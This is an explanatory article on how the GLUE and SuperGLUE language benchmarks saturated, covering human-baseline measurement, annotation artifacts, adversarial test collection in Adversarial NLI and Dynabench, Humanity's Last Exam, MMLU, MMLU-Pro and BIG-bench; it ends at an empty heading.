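# How GLUE and SuperGLUE saturated, and the dynamic and broader language benchmarks that followed

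## How GLUE and SuperGLUE were scored, and what passing the human baseline meant

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation, 2018) and SuperGLUE (2019) are benchmarks for AI systems that process English text. Each is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which let researchers compare systems on the same test. Each benchmark had a leaderboard, a public web page that ranked systems by score. Systems passed the human score on GLUE in little more than a year and on SuperGLUE in under two years.

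Developers in that period first trained a general model on a very large body of raw text, often by having it fill in missing words. They then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on worked examples of one task, such as telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones. GLUE and SuperGLUE supply these examples along with the test. To give the machine scores a point of comparison, researchers also had a sample of people answer test items, and those people's score is the human baseline. The headroom is the gap between the best machine score and that baseline (or the highest attainable score). Once that gap has closed, the benchmark can no longer measure much progress.

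### GLUE

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine tasks drawn from existing datasets. In one, the system judges whether a string of words is a grammatical sentence; in another, whether a film review is positive; and in three, whether two sentences or two questions mean the same thing. The other four are versions of natural language inference (NLI), in which the system reads a text, called the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Some of the training sets are deliberately small, the smallest with 634 examples, to give a system that carries over knowledge from one task to another an advantage over nine systems trained on one task each.

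To enter GLUE, a developer ran a system on the test questions and uploaded its answers to a website, which returned a score for each of the nine tasks and their unweighted average. The developer did not need to see the correct answers, which made cheating harder, but only four of the nine datasets had test labels that had never been public.

The best GLUE average at launch was 70.0. OpenAI's GPT then reached 72.8 and Google's BERT about 80, and by 24 May 2019 the record was 83.9. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, hired crowdworkers to provide the first human baseline measured the same way across all nine tasks. Each worker read short instructions for a task and practised on 20 examples, and only those who got at least 65% right continued. Five workers then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen test items per task (145 for the smallest). The majority answer counted as the human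 answer, which gave an average score of 87.1.

Nangia and Bowman called this estimate conservative, and results on two tasks support them. Linguistics PhD students had earlier scored 71.3 on the grammaticality task, compared with the crowdworkers' 66.4. At identifying duplicate questions from Quora, BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points of F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. But BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and the researchers could not work out instructions for people that matched the labels. However, the 87.1 estimate comes from a five-person vote, which will usually score higher than one worker alone.

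The 3.2-point human lead in May 2019 came from a single task, WNLI, where the system must work out what a pronoun refers to. People scored 95.9% on it, and the best system scored 65.1%, the same as always giving the more common answer. On the other eight tasks, the best system was already level with people, averaging 86.2 to their 85.9. Researchers then found a way to generate extra training data for WNLI and raised machine accuracy on it to 90.4%, which added 2.8 points to the GLUE average. By early July the top GLUE score was 88.4, which was 1.3 points above the human baseline.

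### SuperGLUE

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) had a replacement, *SuperGLUE*, ready almost at once. They publicly called for harder tasks and received about 30 proposals. They wanted tasks that were beyond the best systems of the time but that most college-educated English speakers could solve, which ruled out medical notes and scientific papers. Each task also needed automatic scoring, existing public training data and a simple format. They tested both BERT and a group of crowdworkers on the proposals that met these conditions, and dropped tasks that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT. Eight tasks remained, two of them from GLUE.

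One of the eight tasks, COPA, tests cause and effect. In a sample item, the system reads "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must choose whether the cause was that the sun was rising or that the grass was cut. Another, WSC, is a new version of GLUE's pronoun task. In one item, Mark tells Pete many lies about himself, and Pete puts them in his book. The next sentence is "He should have been more truthful," and the system must decide whether "he" is Pete. "He" is Mark, but a reader can only tell from knowing who lied, because the grammar allows either answer.

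The strongest system when SuperGLUE launched, BERT++ (BERT with extra training on related datasets before fine-tuning), scored 71.5, against a human baseline of 89.8. Some of this 18-point gap came from how the tasks were chosen, because SuperGLUE kept only tasks on which people clearly beat BERT. On PAWS-Wiki, a rejected paraphrase task, BERT scored 91.9% and crowdworkers 84%, and BERT also outscored people on two other rejected tasks. Choosing tasks this way was sensible for a test meant to leave room for improvement, but it makes the starting gap a poor measure of how far machines generally trailed people.

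The scoring rule matters for what came later. Every task counts equally, and where a task has two measures the makers average those first. CommitmentBank (CB), for instance, has a human F1 of 95.8 and a human accuracy of 98.9, so it enters as 97.35. With the tasks in the order of the table below, the human average is

(89.0 + 97.35 + 100 + 66.85 + 91.5 + 93.6 + 80.0 + 100) / 8 = 718.3 / 8 = 89.8.

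The odd figure is 66.85. It belongs to MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, and it is far below anything else people scored.

### January 2021

By early January 2021, two systems had scored above the SuperGLUE human baseline of 89.8. One was a new, larger version of Microsoft's DeBERTa, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a score of 89.9 for a single model and 90.3 for an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several trained models. The other was Google's T5 + Meena, which scored 90.2. VentureBeat reported at the time that Google had not yet explained how it worked.

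DeBERTa refines BERT. Both are Transformers, networks that compute how much each word in a text should affect the interpretation of every other word. BERT represents each word with a single list of numbers that combines its meaning with its position in the sentence. DeBERTa uses two lists, one for content and one for position, and computes the influence of one word on another from both. It adds each word's absolute position only near the end, just before the network predicts a missing word. For SuperGLUE, He and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on slightly distorted versions of its inputs, so that small changes would not alter its answers.

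The scores by task show where the lead came from. Where a task has two measures, the table gives their average.

| Task | What the system must do | Humans | DeBERTa, single | DeBERTa, ensemble | T5 + Meena | Single DeBERTa minus humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 91.3 | +1.4 |
| CB | Judge whether a clause inside a text is true according to it | 97.35 | 96.05 | 96.65 | 96.7 | −1.3 |
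| COPA | Choose the likelier cause or effect | 100 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 97.4 | −3.2 |
| MultiRC | Mark each listed answer to a question true or false | 66.85 | 75.95 | 75.95 | 75.65 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name in a news summary | 91.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 93.85 | +2.8 |
| RTE | Judge whether one text follows from another | 93.6 | 93.2 | 93.2 | 92.7 | −0.4 |
| WiC | Judge whether a word has the same sense twice | 80.0 | 76.4 | 77.5 | 77.9 | −3.6 |
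| WSC | Decide whether a pronoun refers to a given noun | 100 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| Average | | 89.8 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 | +0.1 |

DeBERTa scored below the human baseline on five of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. It trailed by a total of 12.6 points on those five and led by 13.3 on the other three. The difference of 0.7, averaged over eight tasks, gave it an overall lead of 0.1. MultiRC alone accounted for 9.1 of the 13.3 points. Without MultiRC, the human average is higher than DeBERTa's, at 93.1 to 91.9, and also higher than those of the ensemble and T5 + Meena. The human lead on GLUE had also depended on a single task.

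People did badly on MultiRC partly because half of its score is exact match, which gives credit for a question only if every one of its listed answers is marked correctly. People managed that for 51.9% of questions. Under this rule, one error in the answer key can lose a careful reader credit for the whole question. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found such errors in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* For a passage reporting that an art collector died at 81, the key marks "At the age of 81" as true, "81" as false and "80 years old" as true, a pattern no one could reach by understanding the passage. The human figure is also weaker because, as the SuperGLUE paper notes, it comes from only part of the benchmark's MultiRC test set.

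Microsoft called the result an important milestone toward general AI, but wrote that the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) noted that models had passed the human baseline on the average score, but not on every task. Samuel Bowman, who helped create both suites, told VentureBeat there was no reason to think SuperGLUE could detect progress beyond a small remaining margin.

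### How firm was the human score?

The paper by Declerck and colleagues criticizes the word "superhuman", and much of it concerns how researchers had measured human performance. Systems answered every test item, but people did so on only three of the eight scored tasks. The human scores on BoolQ, CB and COPA rest on 100 items each, which for BoolQ is 3% of the test set. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the tasks that the SuperGLUE team measured itself, and nobody reported it for MultiRC. Most tasks combined people's answers by majority vote, but WiC used the average of individual scores, which probably lowered the human score by a few points on a task where people were already ahead.

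The small samples are the easiest of these problems to quantify. If people answer a share p of n randomly drawn items correctly, the standard error of that share (its typical distance from the full-test figure) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For BoolQ, with p = 0.89 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) = 0.031, or about 3 points. BoolQ is one of eight tasks, so it adds an error of about 0.4 points to the human average. DeBERTa's lead as a single model was 0.1 points. Including the sampling error on WiC (300 items) and RTE (500 items) brings the total to about 0.5 points, the size of the ensemble's lead. A different draw of BoolQ questions could have put people back ahead in January 2021, or just as easily have widened the machine's lead.

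Wrong labels and poor pay, by contrast, mostly lower the human score relative to models' scores. One BoolQ question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the labeled answer is yes. An attentive person gets this wrong, while a fine-tuned model sometimes gets such items right because it has trained on thousands of labels from the same source and can learn their quirks. Nangia and Bowman had seen signs of this on GLUE. When they kept only items on which all five workers agreed, the human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7 and BERT's only from 80.5 to 83.5. This comparison somewhat favors people, because the filter selects items that people find easy. But the biggest shifts included those on the two paraphrase tasks, where it had been hardest to write instructions that matched the labels.

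Machines kept improving, and chance in the choice of test items cannot plausibly explain the lead they reached. By October 2022 the top system, Vega v2, averaged 91.3. That is 1.5 points above the human baseline, a lead about three times the sampling error worked out above. In the leaderboard results that Declerck and colleagues collected, people had fallen to eighth place. The best machine scores beat them on five of the eight scored tasks, while people still led on COPA, WiC and WSC. Faulty labels and underpaid workers might explain part of the machines' lead, but nobody has retested people under good conditions to find out. Declerck and colleagues hold that the evidence for superhuman performance is missing, but also that they cannot show people to be better.

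A less convincing objection is to the use of an ordinary average. In *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, Shavrina and Malykh (2021) recomputed the leaderboard with geometric and harmonic means, which are more sensitive to low scores, and found that people ranked first again. That result came from the choice of tasks and had little to do with the choice of mean. Their calculation includes two diagnostic tests that SuperGLUE reports but leaves out of the official score, and people did much better than DeBERTa on both. With those two included, people rank first even on the ordinary average, at 89.4 to 88.3. On the eight scored tasks alone, DeBERTa's lead is larger with the geometric mean than with the ordinary one, because the geometric mean is pulled down more by the lowest human score, which is on MultiRC.

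By the end of 2022, fine-tuned systems had matched the answer keys of these eight datasets more closely than small panels of briefly trained workers had. Whether the systems understood the sentences depends on how they arrived at their answers.

### Annotation artifacts

An annotation artifact is an accidental pattern in a dataset that lets a model guess the answer without doing the task. NLI data are full of them because of how researchers collected the data. A crowdworker saw a premise and wrote three sentences: one that follows from it, one that contradicts it and one that might or might not be true. People who do this for hours develop habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a premise about a woman on a loading dock who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. The worker wrote that there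 are at least three people on the dock (follows), that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family (neutral), and that she is *not* taking money for any of her sticks (contradicts).

The wording of each hypothesis hints at its label. Vague numbers suggest that the hypothesis follows from the premise, an added purpose suggests neutral, and a "not" suggests contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues trained and tested a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It picked the correct label out of three 67% of the time on SNLI, a large NLI dataset, and about 53% of the time on MultiNLI, one of GLUE's nine tasks. Always giving the most common label would be correct about 35% of the time. They then split the test items into easy ones, which this classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. On the version of MultiNLI whose test texts resemble the training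 texts, the best full NLI system they tried scored 77.0% overall, 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones.

That system was older and weaker than BERT, so the finding may not apply to the models that passed the human baselines. *Right for the Wrong Reasons (2019)* tested whether BERT used a related shortcut, assuming that a hypothesis follows whenever all its words appear in the premise. For example, "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not imply that the presidents saw the tourists. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI, but only between 4% and 16% on pairs written so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would give 50%. After training on examples of every kind of sentence in the new test, BERT reached 100%, so the network could learn the distinction, but MultiNLI had provided too little evidence for it. When the researchers held back some kinds of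 sentence from that training, BERT still failed completely on one of them, passives.

Newer models, however, evidently do use the premise. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks (2020)* tested BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and XLNet, with the premises removed. All three fell to about 35% on MultiNLI, no better than always giving one label, while an older type of network kept some of its accuracy. But a model that has only seen complete pairs may break down when half of the input is missing, so the result does not rule out that it relies on giveaway words when the premise is there. Such cues certainly remained in the data, since *Adversarial NLI (2019)* found that RoBERTa still did well on both SNLI and MultiNLI when trained on hypotheses alone.

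GLUE includes a separate set of 1,100 NLI examples that experts wrote to avoid such cues. As a check, a classifier was tested without the premise, and it did no better than chance. In July 2019, when the top headline score was already above the human baseline, the best systems reached a correlation of 0.42 with the correct labels on this set, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. Human experts reached 0.80. The set concentrates on difficult constructions such as double negation, so artifacts in the main tasks cannot explain all of the difference between this result and the headline score.

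Cleaning the data afterwards was hard, because if a researcher deletes every contradiction that contains the word "no", then "no" becomes a sign that the answer is something else. Gururangan and colleagues thought it might work better if, while people are still writing the items, a model flagged those whose wording reveals the answer.

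## Writing test questions against a live model: Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

In 2019, researchers at Facebook and the University of North Carolina built *Adversarial NLI*, a natural language inference benchmark, using adversarial data collection. In this method, a person writes a test item and a model answers it immediately. The writer tries to make the model fail on something that other people get right. The researchers collected items in three rounds, each against a stronger model. They wanted to avoid items whose wording gives away the answer, and the method screens these out because a model that can guess the answer is not fooled. They also wanted the benchmark to outlast GLUE, since somebody could run another round once models caught up.

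### One round of Adversarial NLI

Crowdworkers each received a passage and a target label, and had to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. In one example from round 2, the passage explains that fighters use melee weapons in hand-to-hand combat and ranged weapons from afar. Given the target label "contradiction," the worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat," and the model classified it as following from the passage. Most of the sentence's content words appear in the passage, so the word-overlap shortcut would have led to the same wrong answer.

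The worker could see the probability the model gave each label. If the model had been right, the worker would have tried again, up to five times in round 1 and ten in later rounds. Since it was wrong, the worker wrote down a likely reason, and two other people checked the item. One chose contradiction and the other neutral. A third chose contradiction, so the item stayed. The researchers threw out any item on which the writer and the checkers still disagreed after a third opinion.

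At the end of a round, the researchers put most of the items into a training set, including those the model had answered correctly. The test set held only confirmed model errors. Some of its items came from workers whose writing never appeared in the training data, so a model could not answer those items by learning the workers' habits. The researchers then trained a new model on the enlarged data, and workers wrote the next round's items against it.

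| Round | Model under attack | Source of the passages | Items | Confirmed model errors | RoBERTa's test score after training on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 18,946 | 18.33% | 73.8% |
| 2 | A group of RoBERTa models, one picked at random each turn | Wikipedia | 47,460 | 8.07% | 48.9% |
| 3 | A stronger RoBERTa group | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to articles, texts from GLUE's RTE task | 102,859 | 8.60% | 44.4% |
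| All | | | 169,265 | 9.52% | 53.7% |

The same RoBERTa model scored 92.6% on SNLI and about 91% on MultiNLI, both older NLI datasets. It scored under 50% on rounds 2 and 3, where random guessing would get 33%. XLNet did slightly better, with 50.7% and 48.3%. Models that saw only the hypothesis did poorly on the new test sets, so the method seems to have removed much of the wording that gives away the label.

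Every test item, however, was included because some model had failed it, so these scores do not mean that RoBERTa misread half of all such sentences. BERT necessarily scored zero on round 1, because the test consisted of its own mistakes. The error rates in the table count all the items people wrote, including those the model got right. In round 3, the model disagreed with the writer on 17.47% of items, and checkers confirmed only about half of those disagreements as real errors, or fewer than one item in ten.

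### Dynabench and its error rate

In September 2020, Facebook opened the procedure to the public with Dynabench, a website where anyone could try to fool a current model. It is a dynamic benchmark, meaning that people add or replace items as models improve. As Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, describe it, the site shows a visitor the model's answer within moments, along with the words that most affected it, and other people then check the items that fooled the model. Each task also has its own measure of progress, the validated model error rate:

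validated model error rate = model errors that other people confirm / all items written

The lower the rate, the better the model withstands people who are trying to break it. Dynabench began with four tasks.

| Task | What the model must do | Rounds | Items | Validated model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | Choose among three labels | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | Mark the answer in a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
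| Sentiment | Judge a text positive, negative or neutral | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech | Decide whether a statement is hateful | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

Kiela and colleagues took these rates as clear evidence that language processing was far from solved, but they warned against comparing the tasks with one another. The hate speech items, for instance, came from analysts the researchers had hired and trained, not from crowdworkers. The last model in the hate speech project scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, so a model can have a high error rate against determined attackers and still perform well on other tests.

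The NLI rate of 33.24% is puzzling, because Kiela and colleagues also write that confirmed errors fell below one in ten in the later rounds of *Adversarial NLI*. The rate probably covers only the newest items. Dynabench's 170,294 NLI items equal the 169,265 from the first three rounds plus 1,029, presumably from a fourth round that had just begun. The first three rounds produced about 16,100 confirmed errors, so even if all 1,029 new items had been errors too, the overall rate would be only about 10%. But 342 errors among the new items alone would give 33.24%. With 1,029 items, some whole number of errors would match a given rate to two decimals by chance about one time in ten, so this explanation is not certain.

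If it is right, the confirmed error rate roughly quadrupled between rounds 3 and 4, although nobody had made the models worse. The round 4 target combined two different kinds of network, and the passages came from Wikipedia's featured articles. Different writers may explain more of the increase than either of these changes. Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to find far more errors than crowdworkers did. The rate therefore measures how often particular people find errors in a particular model, and it can track progress only if the people and the texts stay about the same.

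Dynaboard, which followed in 2021, ran developers' models on Dynabench's own servers and scored their speed, memory use, fairness and robustness as well as accuracy. Dynatask then let outside researchers set up their own tasks, and MLCommons, a nonprofit industry consortium, later took over the platform.

### Do the items still represent the task?

People who are paid to fool a model may write strange questions or keep returning to one weak spot. More generally, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that a test that keeps only a model's failures can drop whole skills the task requires, because the model has already learned them. Kiela and colleagues acknowledge the risk. Their answer is to give writers real sentences to edit, which produced more varied items in the sentiment task, and to combine adversarial items with ordinary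 ones. They also argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for systems meant to do critical work.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested the method by randomly assigning 741 crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool a second model, ELECTRA, or questions with no model present. All three groups saw the same passages, taken from the openings of Wikipedia articles, and received the same base pay. Workers facing a model earned an extra 15 cents for each question that fooled it.

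The bonus changed what people asked about. In comparable samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of those written without a model began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers had little reason to ask for them. This supports Bowman and Dahl, since a test made from the questions that fooled BERT would have contained about a third as many "when" questions as one written without a model.

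Kaushik and colleagues then trained models on equal amounts of each kind of data. After training on questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% of the questions in an older adversarial test, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On outside datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. It gave BERT significantly higher scores on nine of 12 datasets, six of them by more than 10 points. Training on a random sample of the adversarial writers' questions also tended to work better than training only on those that fooled the model. These results make it hard to treat success on adversarial questions as a measure of general question-answering skill, although questions that are poor for training can still make a useful test.

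A single round may be too few, however. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds of NLI collection on just ten paragraphs so that models could improve quickly. One group of workers wrote hypotheses without a model, another wrote against a model that never changed, and a third wrote against a model retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 hypotheses. Experts wrote the final test of about 1,000 items without a model.

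Ordinary data gave the best model for the first four rounds. By round 20, the model trained on data from the retrained opponent made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It reached 84.4% accuracy, while people scored 93.2%. Its training data also had fewer artifacts. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary data. Since the expert test was not adversarial, the drop in errors is the best evidence that the method can teach a model more than how to answer adversarial questions. But the benefit did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs, as all three kinds of data led to about the same accuracy on two outside NLI tests.

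### Is the test fair to the model under attack?

*Adversarial NLI* contains evidence that a benchmark built from one model's mistakes may be unfair to that model and similar ones. In round 2, annotators wrote questions to fool RoBERTa models trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, a fact-checking dataset and the data from round 1. A RoBERTa model with that training scored 19.3% on the round 2 test, while BERT, a weaker model with similar training, scored 32.6%. BERT's score was no better than guessing, but RoBERTa's was worse than guessing because the test was built from the errors of such models.

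In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the effect with 18 models. Having people write a new test against each model would have been expensive, so they mostly filtered existing tests. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the items, removed the test items that these classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process. They then tested all 18 models on the remaining items.

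Filtering made the tests harder. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The filtered scores, between 35% and 45%, were so close together that a few items could change the ranking. The ranking also depended on which model had done the filtering. Almost every model fell several places when the researchers used it as the filter, and none rose. The original human labelers had also disagreed more often on the items that survived filtering. Some of these items may be difficult and others ambiguous or wrong, but accuracy counts them all equally.

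In a smaller check on *Adversarial NLI*, most models trained only on older data scored at chance on rounds 2 and 3, and RoBERTa scored well below chance. Phang and colleagues treat this result cautiously because human writers had tried to fool only two of their models.

Kiela and colleagues reply that writers can face several different kinds of model at once, as in round 4, which should spread the disadvantage more evenly among current models. They concede that this gives no guarantee about future ones. Bowman and Dahl add that a developer could climb the leaderboard with a model that makes as many errors as the attacked one, as long as the errors are different, because the test has few items that would catch them.

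### Changing tests and higher costs

When the test items change every round, scores from different years cannot be compared directly. Kiela and colleagues point out that machine translation researchers already accept this, because their main competition uses new test texts each time. They also recommend testing models on every past round as well as the current one, perhaps giving older rounds less weight. This works for ranking current models, but it is less useful for tracking long-term progress unless researchers keep running old models on new items. Even then, the comparison is biased against the models that the question writers were trying to fool.

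Adversarial items also cost more. Writing and checking one for *Adversarial NLI* cost about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, and the price should rise as models become harder to fool. Kiela and colleagues call the extra expense a research bet that each item will be worth more and the benchmark will last longer. Wallace and colleagues paid about twice as much for adversarial items as for ordinary ones, but still found them better value for training over many rounds.

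Bowman and Dahl want a benchmark to cover the whole task, have reliable labels, contain enough items to separate good systems, and discourage harmful social bias. They argue that choosing items because a model fails them ensures none of these. They would rather spend the money on static tests, which could meet these criteria if they were much larger or harder and people checked them more carefully. They estimate that 500,000 NLI items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

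The evidence so far favors them on ranking models. But attacking a model is a more direct way than a larger static test to find out whether its high score hides failures that ordinary people can easily produce.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, also selected questions that models got wrong, but its questions were much harder. Nearly 1,000 experts, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, contributed and shared a prize pool of $500,000. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

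Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on several of the strongest models available. The organizers rejected questions the models answered correctly, though a multiple-choice question could pass if the models did worse on average than random guessing. The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed and went on to two rounds of expert review. Scale Labs reports that this produced 2,700 public questions, which the organizers cut to 2,500 after getting outside feedback and removing questions whose answers people could look up. They also kept a private set to detect models that had merely adapted to the public one. Unlike in *Adversarial NLI*, nobody retrained the models between rounds, so the public exam is a static benchmark whose questions were selected adversarially.

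At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 8.0%. The organizers say these low scores are partly by design and that small changes near zero mean little. Models scored above zero partly because their answers vary between attempts. More than four in five logged attempts to stump the models had failed, so the launch scores reflect performance on the questions left after the models had answered most of what experts tried.

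Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share of questions with wrong official answers. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a correct response to a faulty question counts as a failure. The faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%, and human reviewers must then find those questions. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam missed some. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Experts who later audited all 2,500 questions approved 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the corrections.

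The organizers had thought models could plausibly pass 50% on *Humanity's Last Exam* by the end of 2025. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the exam's leaderboard at Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, with 55.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%. The following month the organizers released HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has scored 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. These scores are probably higher than August's partly because the questions are cleaner and partly because the models are newer.

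## Testing more broadly: MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM

Because GLUE and SuperGLUE relied on fine-tuning, every task needed its own training data. Labelled examples are slow and expensive to collect, so such a suite could hardly cover fifty subjects. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, made much of this data unnecessary. A researcher could describe a task in a prompt (the text a model receives as input), add a few solved examples, and let the model continue the text. This is called few-shot evaluation, or zero-shot evaluation if the prompt contains no solved examples. The model's parameters don't change, so a test needs no training data beyond the examples in the prompt.

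In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) saw another advantage in not training a model on a dataset, since the model then has little chance to pick up the dataset's annotation artifacts.

But scores depend heavily on the prompt. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested Meta's OPT on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a short text. OPT scored 79.1% when it rated each option separately, without solved examples. It scored 30.2%, close to guessing, when it saw all the options together, as in an ordinary exam, after five solved examples.

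### MMLU

Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in September 2020. Students had collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice questions for graduate admissions and medical licensing exams. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options. One high school mathematics question is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the answer is 76.

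The prompt names the subject, gives up to five solved questions, and ends with the new question and the word "Answer". The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability of coming next. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing gives 25%.

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, while its smaller versions, with up to 13 billion parameters, did no better than guessing. GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Size was not the only factor, since the best score at launch was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, which had only 11 billion parameters but had been fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets.

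Crowdworkers scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, without giving experts the test, that experts would score about 89.8%, which happens to match the SuperGLUE human baseline. For subjects where MMLU drew on a real exam, they used the 95th-percentile score, which is about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. For the other subjects, they made an educated guess. The estimate describes a team of strong specialists, each answering questions in their own field, and the method is too imprecise to justify a decimal place.

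### MMLU after 2023

GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and for more than a year other leading models scored about the same, so a difference in prompting could decide which model was ahead. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes how Google compared a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra with GPT-4's result. Gemini had used a more elaborate method that included step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-4 had used the usual method of answering after five examples. Gemini scored 83.7% with the usual method, so Google's choice of method put it ahead of GPT-4 and just above the expert estimate.

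Some of the remaining mistakes were in the answer key. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions were faulty, and about a third had the wrong answer marked as correct. Many errors came from copying text from the original source. In college chemistry, part of a question sometimes became option A, which pushed out option D. A model that answered every sound question correctly would score at least 93.5%, so the best models, which score near 90%, have little room left to improve on the benchmark.

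The evidence that these errors distort rankings is weaker than it looks. Gema and colleagues write that Llama 3.1 405B rises from 16th to first in virology when the faulty questions are removed. But the 16th place seems to come from a ranking of more than 50 models, and the first place from a ranking of only ten. Among those ten, Llama rises from eighth to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 questions remain, and three correct answers separate first place from tenth.

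Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version of MMLU. They removed 5,886 questions that most of eight small models could answer, and added university-level science and mathematics problems. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote more wrong options, which raised the number of options per question from four to as many as ten. Some of the new options were in fact correct, so another model flagged suspicious ones and experts checked them. The final set has 12,032 questions.

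GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro and GPT-4 Turbo 63.7%, a gap of 9 points, compared with only 1 point on MMLU. Reasoning step by step raised GPT-4o's score on MMLU-Pro by 19 points, whereas it had not helped most models on MMLU. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, then replaced MMLU with MMLU-Pro on its leaderboard. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that the old leaderboard's tests had been contaminated and that models' scores on them were close to the human level.

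Some developers still publish MMLU scores. LLM Reference's *Benchmark Leaderboard*, a site that collects results from many sources, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 90.1% and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 89.4%, citing the developers' pages. The site mixes results from different prompting methods, so differences of a point or less mean little.

### BIG-bench

While the MMLU team chose its own subjects, BIG-bench (2022) took tasks from anyone. Contributors submitted them on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where other participants reviewed them in public. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author was one of the contributors, 450 people from 132 institutions produced 204 tasks that they believed were beyond the models of the time. The tasks include logic puzzles, biology and physics problems, and tests for social bias. Experts checked how the problems were built and attempted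 them to provide a human baseline.

Larger models did better, but all scored poorly compared with people. On tasks that mostly need knowledge, scores rose gradually with model size. On tasks with several steps, or with a scoring rule that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, scores sometimes stayed low and then jumped as models grew.

A score can jump like this without a sudden change in the model. Suppose a problem has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and only a fully correct answer counts. If errors are independent, the model solves p¹⁰ of these problems. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. MMLU isn't scored this way, since each answer is a single letter, but GPT-3's score on it also jumped between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. GPT-3 had no version between those sizes, so we don't know how the score would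 have changed between them.

### BIG-Bench Hard and its successor

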